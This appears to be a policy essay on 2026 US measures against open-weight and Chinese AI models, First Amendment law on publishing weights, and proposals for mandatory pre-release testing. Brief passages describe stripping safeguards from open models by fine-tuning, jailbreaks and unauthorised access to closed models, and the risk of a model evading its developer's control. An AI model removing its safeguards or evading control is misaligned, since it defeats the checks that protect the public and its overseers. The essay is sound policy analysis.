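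The firmest restriction on users in force is a Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, that bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The ban is narrow. It does not cover the Alibaba model that, as Reuters found in September, a federal website was using to help people search proposed regulations.

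### The House inquiry and the disclosure plan

In April, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, began investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The two committees' report of 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that Chinese open models are already widely used and that the United States has no open alternative that matches them on price and performance.

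The report recommends banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Other private companies could still use them. The chairmen object to the models' origin and want a national programme to build American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training.

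A ban on Chinese models in contract work could also affect products built on those models and companies' work for private customers. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a contractor's programmers might use a Chinese-derived model without choosing to. A company with both government and private customers might find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to maintain two systems.

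The foreword compares the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later took years and billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is useful as a warning about dependence, but replacing a model is usually easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers. A firm that calls a model through a standard interface can switch suppliers by changing its software, though a firm that has fine-tuned a model on its own data and built a product around it would have more work to redo.

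Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, supports the idea of an American open-weight programme but finds the report's account of security risks "a bit handwavy". The report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren thinks this is true of any AI system. He notes that DoorDash already treats all the model's output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering.

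These recommendations have no legal force, and their sponsors will lose their chairmanships in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress after winning them in November. Many Democrats also want a firmer policy towards China, but the new committee leaders may have different priorities.

Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to Reuters. Its sources presented the plan as a way to discourage use without new restrictions. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, would have to post such a notice. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. A notice is easy to post, so any deterrent effect would come from customers, investors and members of Congress reading it. Airbnb has kept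 using Qwen even though this is already public, but other companies may be more easily embarrassed.

### A ban that leaves the download page open

Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has said that barring companies from hosting or using a model could effectively ban it even if people continued to download it. This is plausible for the largest open models, because most users depend on hosting companies such as Microsoft and Google. If American hosts stopped offering a model and businesses could not run it themselves, most Americans would have no practical way to use it, even though the developer had published the weights and the government had not banned their release.

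The administration considered something similar in 2025. Under a draft executive order that Axios described, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order's effect would have depended on what the guarantee covered. A host can check that files are intact, isolate the model from sensitive data and test its output, but it cannot prove that the model has no hidden flaws, and the House report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss them. No careful company could guarantee against hidden flaws, so requiring that would have been a de facto ban on hosting. A guarantee limited to specified checks would still have been a burden, but one that large hosts could bear.

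Even under a strict rule, people could run small open models on a laptop or rent machines in other countries, and a rule that covered only hosting would not stop a large business from running a model on its own hardware. Mollick's point is therefore strongest when a rule covers both hosting and business use, and when the model is too big for ordinary machines. In that case, only individuals with money or technical skill and people willing to ignore the law could still use the model.

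### The measures compared

The five questions set out earlier are about publishing weights. In the table below, they are about deployment where a measure covers closed models, and about use where it covers Chinese models.

| Measure | Can anyone comply and go ahead? | Whom does it stop? | Is there another route? | How long does it last? | Can those affected remove the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
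| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, it imposes no duty on developers | Nobody by itself | None needed | No end date | There is no obstacle in the order itself |
| Letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Only with nationality checks that Anthropic did not have | All users of two models | Anthropic's other models and rival services | 18 days | Partly, but Commerce decided when to lift it |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Yes, with a small group of customers | Everyone outside that group | OpenAI's earlier models | About 12 days | Only by satisfying officials, who published no criteria |
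| August framework | Yes | No open developer, on the reported terms | Declining the review, at some risk | Up to 30 days, plus the time for trusted partners | Uncertain while the threshold is secret |
| Sanctions or an Entity List entry | Depends on the terms | Nobody through new action so far, apart from cautious companies | Models from developers not listed | Until the government lifts it | Users cannot, except by switching models |
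| DeepSeek order | No | Federal civilian agencies | Any other permitted model | In force in November | No |
| House recommendations | No, for agencies and contract work | Agencies, contractors and some infrastructure operators | Models from other countries, often at a higher price | Not in force | Only by switching models |
| Disclosure plan | Yes, by posting a notice | Companies that fear bad publicity | Switching models | Not in force | Yes |
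| Hosting rule considered in 2025 | Depends on the guarantee | Hosts, and customers without hardware | Private hardware or foreign hosts | Not in force | Not if the guarantee covers hidden flaws |

The Anthropic letter is the clearest case of a measure that stopped people who had a legal right to go ahead. The interruption turned out to be temporary, but on 12 June nobody outside the government could know that it would end within the month. If a model's value halves every four months, as in the earlier invented example, the model loses about a tenth of its value in 18 days, which a frontier laboratory can absorb. The harm to planning may be greater, because every developer now has to allow for a stop of unknown length.

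The table lists no measure in force that prevents an American developer from publishing open weights. The main reason is the exemption in the August framework, which depends on an unpublished document that officials can change without notice.

### What developers released and what Americans used

American developers have continued to publish weights. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, six days after officials presented the framework. Reuters also names Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam as American open-weight models, but it gives no release dates for them, and Nvidia began the Nemotron series well before 2026. Muse Glimmer is therefore the clearest example of a notable American release since the June order.

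This record rules out a general ban in practice, but it doesn't show how officials would treat a frontier release. According to the House report, no American open model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. No American laboratory has tried to publish a model as capable at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, which would be the real test of how officials respond. The 2026 measures did not cause this, because the leading American laboratories were already keeping their best models closed for commercial reasons.

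The pressure has had little visible effect on use so far. In August, 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. In October, the three most popular models on the platform were Chinese, according to Reuters. These figures do not establish a trend, because one is a share of American requests, the other is a ranking of models by use on the platform, and neither comes with a comparable figure from before June.

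OpenRouter is also an unusual sample. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more about price than most businesses do. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The data omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which would make open models look more popular than they are. They also omit companies that run open models on their own servers, which would make open models look less popular. The House report stresses only the second problem, warning that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models.

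Cursor gave the first sign of retreat when it told the House committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". No rule required this, so it looks like the kind of deterrence that Dean Ball predicted in July. But Cursor also has a commercial reason to stop building on Moonshot's models, because SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models.

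## What courts can review in a formal ban and in an informal one

Whether a restriction is written down matters most when someone challenges it in court. A judge can read a statute or an order, decide whether the government had the power to adopt it, and block it if it didn't. Much of the American pressure on AI companies in 2026 consisted of private requests and public threats, which give a court little text to examine and often no rule to block.

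Companies took written AI laws to court that year. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing in part that the state was trying to influence the output of xAI's models. In March a federal judge found the law probably constitutional, partly because nothing in its wording suggested that aim, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). In July xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, a law Mike Masnick called "ridiculously overbroad" on Techdirt. The California ruling went against xAI, but the company could contest the law's wording, and the judge had to give reasons for the decision.

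### Getting into court

A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably repair. A developer that has finished weights and plans to publish them would have standing to challenge a statute that forbade publication. It could sue before publishing, because the Supreme Court allows such challenges when the threat of enforcement is credible.

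In a post quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball asked who outside the laboratories could bring First Amendment suits over frontier AI. A university researcher who wants to publish a modified model probably could, since a ban would stop the researcher just as it stops a company. Someone who only hopes to download a model has a weaker claim.

A suit against a federal agency usually also requires a final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A refused licence normally meets both conditions. An invitation to a voluntary review formally meets neither, because a developer that ignores it breaks no rule. Suing over delay is no easier, because a court can order an agency to take only those steps that the law requires, and no law required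 officials to tell OpenAI that it could launch GPT-5.6.

Export controls are formal, but the law partly shields them from court review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company that receives a letter like Anthropic's therefore cannot use the usual claim that the agency acted arbitrarily. It can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers, as the Anthropic customer argued in the lawsuit, or that Commerce violated the Constitution. For a developer of open weights, the constitutional argument would mainly concern free speech.

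### From source code to weights

The argument that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights starts from two cases about encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department classed it as a munition and said he did. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected his source code, the text that programmers write and read. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can also control a computer, but the majority held that expression does not lose its protection because it has a practical function.

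Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed with the Bernstein panel that the First Amendment protects source code. It held that the code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it.

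Neither case left a precedent against export controls on code. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the dispute ended before they ruled. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the trial court because the Commerce Department had just amended its rules. Both opinions are influential for their reasoning, but only *Junger* binds lower courts, and only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

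Both cases were about text that a trained person can read. Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, while the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro, printed as digits, would fill roughly a billion. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this difference is decisive. Weights tell a machine how to turn an input into an output, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by looking at them. He compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. The Bernstein panel expressly declined to rule on object code.

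He also responds to the objection that researchers learn a great deal from having a model's weights. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock, but this does not make padlocks speech. If an object were speech because it conveyed information about itself, everything would be speech.

Paradis (2024) makes the best case on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, which argues that weights are data rather than code. Algorithms carry out instructions, and the weights they work on are a compressed representation of an enormous body of human writing. People chose that writing and decided how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that compiling and curating other people's speech is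 itself expressive. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and under this argument the difference is a viewpoint that the developer built in.

Paradis argues that the First Amendment can protect a model's weights even though nobody can read the numbers. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, but the First Amendment protects the song they encode. Courts also protect instrumental music as fully as lyrics, even though it has no literal meaning.

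The compact disc is a weaker comparison than it looks, because a disc plays back a performance that someone recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody composed, in answer to questions its developer never saw. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly notes that everyone at OpenAI may disagree with ChatGPT's choice of favourite Beatle. Rozenshtein acknowledges that his comparison with object code also has a gap. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the game is sold as object code, since that would deprive players of protected expression. A ban on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who use the model.

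Barthold (2026) supplies part of that argument in *AI + 1A*, writing that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, which would cover a chatbot's answers. Rozenshtein replies that most people use hosted models and so do not need the weights. That is true of most people, but a hospital that must keep its records in-house does need them, as does anyone who wants answers that hosted services refuse to give. The Bernstein panel also put little emphasis on substitutes. It observed that Adam Smith's ability to work without equations would not justify censoring economists who use them.

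The users' argument is probably stronger, because it does not require a judge to find that a list of numbers expresses a message. But it leaves open whether a right to use a model includes a right to own a copy. The policy paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle still called the status of weights unclear at the end of October 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

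### How hard a court would look

A court would require a stronger justification for a release ban if publishing weights counts as speech. Otherwise, it would ask only whether the ban is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and almost any safety reason would pass that test.

A court applies intermediate scrutiny when the government regulates what an act does and affects its message only incidentally. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. According to FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, the government's rule must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict expression no more than that interest requires. Paradis thinks courts should apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on weights, which would require a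 compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. He notes that courts have upheld laws even under this test when national security was at stake.

The Sixth Circuit stressed that under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will in fact reduce them. A ban that bound only American developers could have trouble with the second requirement, since anyone could still download a similar model from a Chinese company. But restrictions can survive this test. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

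Which of the two tests applies may depend on the danger the government cites. If officials want to stop a model because it can break into computers, they are objecting to something it does, but if they want to stop it because it can explain how to make a virus more contagious, they are objecting to information it gives people. Courts usually review rules aimed at the content of speech more strictly. A ban that uses a single capability threshold for both dangers could therefore face a different test for each.

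### Permission before publication

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, partly because licensing officials can suppress unwelcome speech without saying so and because people who need a licence start to censor themselves. The Bernstein panel cited evidence that software vendors avoided criticising the export regulators because they needed licences from them.

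This suspicion applies to rules directed at expression. A city can require a newspaper to get a building permit for a new printing plant, because everyone who builds needs one. American controls on advanced chips are closer to the building permit, although they make it harder to train a model. A licence requirement for publishing weights would apply to publication itself.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) established the safeguards that a licensing rule needs. Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him for not asking. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set three conditions. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor must also go to court to suppress the film and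 prove the case there, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue. Judges disagree about whether this last condition applies to every licensing scheme.

The export rules in *Bernstein* failed badly. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Officials had to decide internal appeals within "a reasonable time", and the regulations barred judicial review of the final decision. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the panel considered little better than no standard. The panel held that when officials have this much discretion over expression, an author can challenge the whole scheme without first applying for a licence. It also considered the government's motive irrelevant, so officials could not have saved the scheme by showing they cared only about what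 the software did.

Vagle argues that any regime for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, because a court could strike down a licensing law without them years later if it decides that weights are speech. A version that followed *Freedman* might require a licence only for models that score above a published level on a named test. To stop a release, the agency would have to sue within 30 days of receiving a complete application, then prove that the model had scored above that level. The judge would also have a fixed deadline to rule. If the agency did not sue in time, the developer could publish on the 31st day.

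The automatic permission is the hardest part to accept for weights. If a censor misses a deadline and a harmful film opens, the state can still prosecute the exhibitor and stop later showings, but nobody can get back dangerous weights that a developer publishes after an agency misses its deadline. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint to keep things as they are while a judge considers the case, so a legislature could hold the weights back until the ruling, provided that the period stayed short. The process would also need judges who could assess a model's abilities, and a way for the developer to answer classified evidence.

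Courts can also uphold a restraint if publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. The government failed to show this about the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in 1971. In 1979 a trial judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case months later after a newspaper published similar material. The government's case against releasing an American model could be undermined in the same way if similar weights were already available abroad.

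In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let the government censor a draft report on how many national-security demands Twitter had received. EFF, a digital-rights group that had earlier represented Bernstein, called the opinion dangerous. The decision is a limited guide to cases about model weights, because a developer makes its weights itself, while Twitter's information came from the government's own secret demands. But it suggests that judges can defer to officials who say that publication would damage security.

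### Pressure without an order

Officials can also suppress speech by pressuring the people who distribute it. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people's morals. The commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned the unsold copies.

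In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the commission argued that it had only given advice, which distributors were free to ignore. The Supreme Court looked at what the commission had done and found a system of informal censorship without any of the safeguards of a formal one. The commission had never contacted the plaintiffs, who were publishers, but the Court let them sue because the pressure on the distributor had cut their sales. A developer would be in much the same position if an American hosting service removed its model after an official informally asked it to.

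In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court explained how to tell a threat from persuasion. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, the same department that will now administer the state's frontier AI law. According to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and try to persuade, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress speech. To decide whether an official has made a threat, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

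The NRA won only the right to continue its case. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. An official who pressures a company over AI models would have an even stronger claim to immunity, because it is unclear whether the law protects weights. A developer would therefore do better to seek a court order stopping the pressure than to seek damages.

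*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, makes such an order difficult to get. Two states and five social-media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about the pandemic and the 2020 election. The Supreme Court did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone, because it found that no plaintiff had standing. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. The plaintiffs needed evidence linking a particular official's pressure to a platform's action against their own posts, and a real likelihood that it would happen again. The Court also held that people could not sue merely because they wanted to read what others might have posted.

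Many companies that drop a Chinese model will also have commercial reasons, as Cursor would. If Moonshot blamed the government for such a decision, it would have to separate the effect of government pressure from those reasons. It would also face the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American hosts and users have those rights, but a host that depends on federal contracts may prefer not to sue.

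A developer that challenges informal pressure must therefore prove that an official made a threat, that the threat caused its loss, and that the threat is likely to continue or recur. It must also show that the government suppressed something the First Amendment protects. A developer fighting a statute can also argue, for example, that Congress had no power to pass it or that its terms are too vague. A developer challenging a remark with no legal force may have only the speech claim, so it matters even more that the law is unsettled on whether the First Amendment protects model weights.

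### Challenging the European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives developers something more definite to challenge in court. Although the Commission only "requests" that a provider restrict or recall a model, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision addressed to it, and can appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts can also cancel or change the fine.

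The provider could argue that the Commission misread the Act, gave inadequate reasons, or chose a harsher measure than the risk required, without having to establish that weights are speech. But judges usually give the Commission some latitude on technical questions, and its decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A provider can also sue if the Commission unlawfully fails to act, although the seed company that won such a case in 2013 had applied for approval twelve years earlier.

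EU courts can review a document only if it has binding legal effects, whatever its title. In 2018 the Court of Justice refused to hear Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding. A Commission official who privately advised a laboratory in Paris to keep its weights closed would be about as hard to sue as an American official who did the same.

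### One laboratory, told twice

A hypothetical small laboratory in Ohio has trained a strong open model and plans to publish it in a month. In the first case, Congress has banned the release of any model that scores above a set level on a government cyber test, and the laboratory's model scores above that level.

The laboratory can sue at once and ask the judge to suspend the law while the case continues. It has standing because the statute plainly covers its model and carries a penalty. *Junger* binds the trial judge, so the laboratory can rely on protection for its source code, but it will have to argue from first principles that the weights are protected too. The government will have to defend the law, and if the judge applies either form of heightened scrutiny, it will have to produce evidence that the model is dangerous and that the ban helps. The laboratory may well lose, but it will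 then have written reasons and can appeal. If it wins, the order will probably protect only the laboratory, because in 2025 the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people outside the case. Other developers can still cite the ruling.

Now suppose no such law exists. A Commerce Department official calls the laboratory's founder and says that publishing the model would be unwise. The founder remembers what happened to Anthropic and postpones the release.

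The laboratory has no statute to challenge and no final decision to appeal. Its best claim is coercion, under *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*. The department's power over the laboratory supports that claim, but "unwise" is a mild word, and the official mentioned no consequences. The government will describe the call as advice. The laboratory can show that it was the target, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not, but it must also prove that it would have published the model without the call. Its only record of the conversation may be the founder's notes. If the official promises not to call again, the judge may find that there is no conduct left to forbid. The model is also getting older while the case continues, and the laboratory's investors may not want to sue a department that can impose a licence requirement by letter.

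The founder could write back and ask whether any rule forbids the release. Bernstein and Junger both began by asking officials for their position. The official might not reply. But a written answer that no rule forbids the release would make publishing safer, and a letter imposing a licence requirement would at least give the laboratory a decision to challenge.

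## The argument that mandatory testing would ban capable open models

A law can treat open and closed models identically and still stop only the open ones. Critics expect this result from mandatory safety testing, which Dario Amodei called for on 27 July 2026 in the same statement in which he denied wanting to ban open weights. Most of them state only part of their reasoning. In full, it has four premises:

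1. Developers must submit every model above a capability threshold for testing before release, and the government may block a dangerous one.
2. A sound test of an open model must assume that users can remove its safeguards.
3. Open models will soon have abilities that officials would judge dangerous without safeguards.
4. No available safeguard reliably survives attempts to remove it.

Therefore the government would block every open model at that level, although the rule never mentions openness.

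The premises do not quite guarantee the conclusion. Officials who are allowed to block a model can decide not to. The argument also needs "dangerous" to mean the same thing in premises 1 and 3, but a model can alarm experts without meeting the legal standard for blocking it. Finally, the rule would stop only developers the government has power over, so a company in Beijing might still publish its model.

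### Anthropic's proposal

In its July statement, Anthropic asks for models to be tested before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last being the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Open and closed models would face the same tests, and less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wrote that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

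Earlier in the statement, he wrote that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the models. But he thought there might be promising ways to make them safer, including research by Anthropic and AE Studio. He therefore accepted most of the reasoning behind premise 2 and left premise 4 open.

The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already addressed this in June, calling for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the standard was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would be tied to a company's global revenue.

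In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and came from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's control. The expected harm would also have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or severely injured. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could act on its own.

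Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were angry that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. On 30 November Amodei published a new outline for legislation. The outline again included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

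Anthropic's texts also differ on which models the rules would cover. In its July statement, Anthropic asks for tests of "all sufficiently capable models". Its June framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distillation, would have to test it under the July statement but not under the June framework. If Congress followed the June framework, the conclusion of the four-premise argument would hold only for large developers.

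### Alexander and Lambert on where this leads

Scott Alexander, a blogger with close ties to the AI safety movement, considered the July statement ambiguous. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, he pointed out that Anthropic supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. As far as he could tell, Anthropic had addressed this only by "inviting readers to draw the obvious conclusion". This is slightly unfair, since Amodei did mention research that might make such models safe to publish. But he did not say what he expected to happen if that research failed.

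Alexander does not think the safety movement is trying to abolish open models. He writes that most of its organisations have stayed neutral and that a few have proposed policies that are "contingently incompatible" with open-weight AI. The conflict is contingent because it depends on facts that could change, such as how well safeguards hold. He thinks people who support such policies should openly admit the incidental damage to open models.

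He opposes campaigning for a ban now. He expects a government to ban open models soon after the first serious AI-assisted attack, and he thinks small attacks will probably come before catastrophic ones. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published *6 months to live for open models* on 12 July, before the release of Kimi K3. Lambert (2026) thought the most likely government action was "to ban or indefinitely delay" any open model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected such a model within six months. He also predicted that officials would raise the permitted capability level more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their developers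 lobby more effectively.

By early December the government had taken no such action. The August review framework exempted open models, and Moonshot had published two strong ones since Lambert wrote. His six-month prediction runs until January and could still come true, but officials have so far moved in the opposite direction. His point about the permitted level rising slowly will stay relevant for longer, because it applies to any testing law under which officials decide when to relax the standard.

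### Whether testing has to include a power to block

A government can require tests without being able to stop a release. California makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, and Illinois will make them hire auditors, but neither state requires a model to pass a test. Defenders can use test results to learn what to prepare for, and customers can use them to choose a model. The results can also change a developer's plans. OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing and then published it, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. A law that required tests but could not block a release would make premise 1 false, and open developers could object only to the cost of testing.

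Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks such a law would be too weak. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), he argues that for mandatory reviews to be effective, the government must ban dangerous models that fail them. A ban matters more for open models than for closed ones. If a developer deploys a closed model despite a test revealing a danger, officials can still press the developer to withdraw it, but they cannot do this with published weights.

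The main bills in Congress take MacCarthy's side on blocking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. This is a licence requirement, and so a de jure ban on unapproved release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards.
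- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Senate negotiators had been working on a separate measure that would let officials block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). OpenAI also wants "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Premise 1 therefore fairly describes what influential people are proposing, but not current American law.

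Opponents of these proposals usually accept that testing would come with a power to block models, and they object to that power. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long waits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes him as predicting "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks also thought testing would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that the government could have put far more pressure on Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon if officials could easily have held up all its models.

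A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November partly addresses the objection about queues. Under their American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the value of a release halves every four months, as in the earlier invented example, a 60-day wait leaves about 71% of it. That is a real loss, but few developers would abandon a valuable release over it.

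The deadline would not help a developer whose model the agency considered dangerous. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations to deploy the model, and if the agency recommended making the safeguards impossible to remove, an open developer might be unable to comply. The bill also requires a new review when a developer substantially modifies a model and then deploys it. This requirement makes sense for a company that updates its own service, but it would do little about strangers who modify downloaded weights, since the most dangerous of them would not apply for a review.

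### Testing a model without its safeguards

Suppose a government lab tests a new open model on 100 simulated cyberattacks, and the law treats a model that completes 50 or more as dangerous. (The numbers are invented.) With its safeguards in place, the model refuses nearly every request and completes 5 attacks. After a day of fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, it completes 60. The best open model already available, published abroad, completes 55 after the same fine-tuning.

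Whether the model passes depends on what the lab measures. The model passes easily as published but fails without its safeguards. If the lab measures marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to what people can already do, the result is five more attacks out of 100, which officials might reasonably accept.

Premise 2 rightly rules out testing only the published version of a model, because that would show only how the model behaves for well-intentioned users. Transformer reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Anyone who wants a model without safeguards can therefore often download one without having to modify it themselves.

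Marginal risk is a better objection to premise 2. Blocking an American model protects nobody from an ability that a Chinese model already provides. But if officials compare each model only with the one before, they could approve many small increases that add up to a large one. In the example, nine releases that each added five attacks would take open models from 55 to 100. Officials could prevent this by comparing every new model with what was available on a fixed date, but they would eventually be blocking models that were hardly better than those already in circulation. The law would have to specify which comparison to use.

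Critics also argue that it is unfair to test an open model with its safeguards removed while trusting a closed model's safeguards. Lambert notes that users continue to jailbreak closed models, and that members of a Discord group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos when it was available only to a very small circle. He thinks that if a model is truly dangerous, its developer should not let outsiders query it directly through a service. MacCarthy similarly argues that fine-tuning and distillation can remove or bypass closed models' safeguards.

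Testing every model with its safeguards removed would end the unfairness, but nearly every frontier model, open or closed, would then fail. Commerce came close to applying this standard in June when, by Anthropic's account, it restricted Fable 5 over one jailbreak. A law that strict would probably not last, because the government and most large companies depend on closed models.

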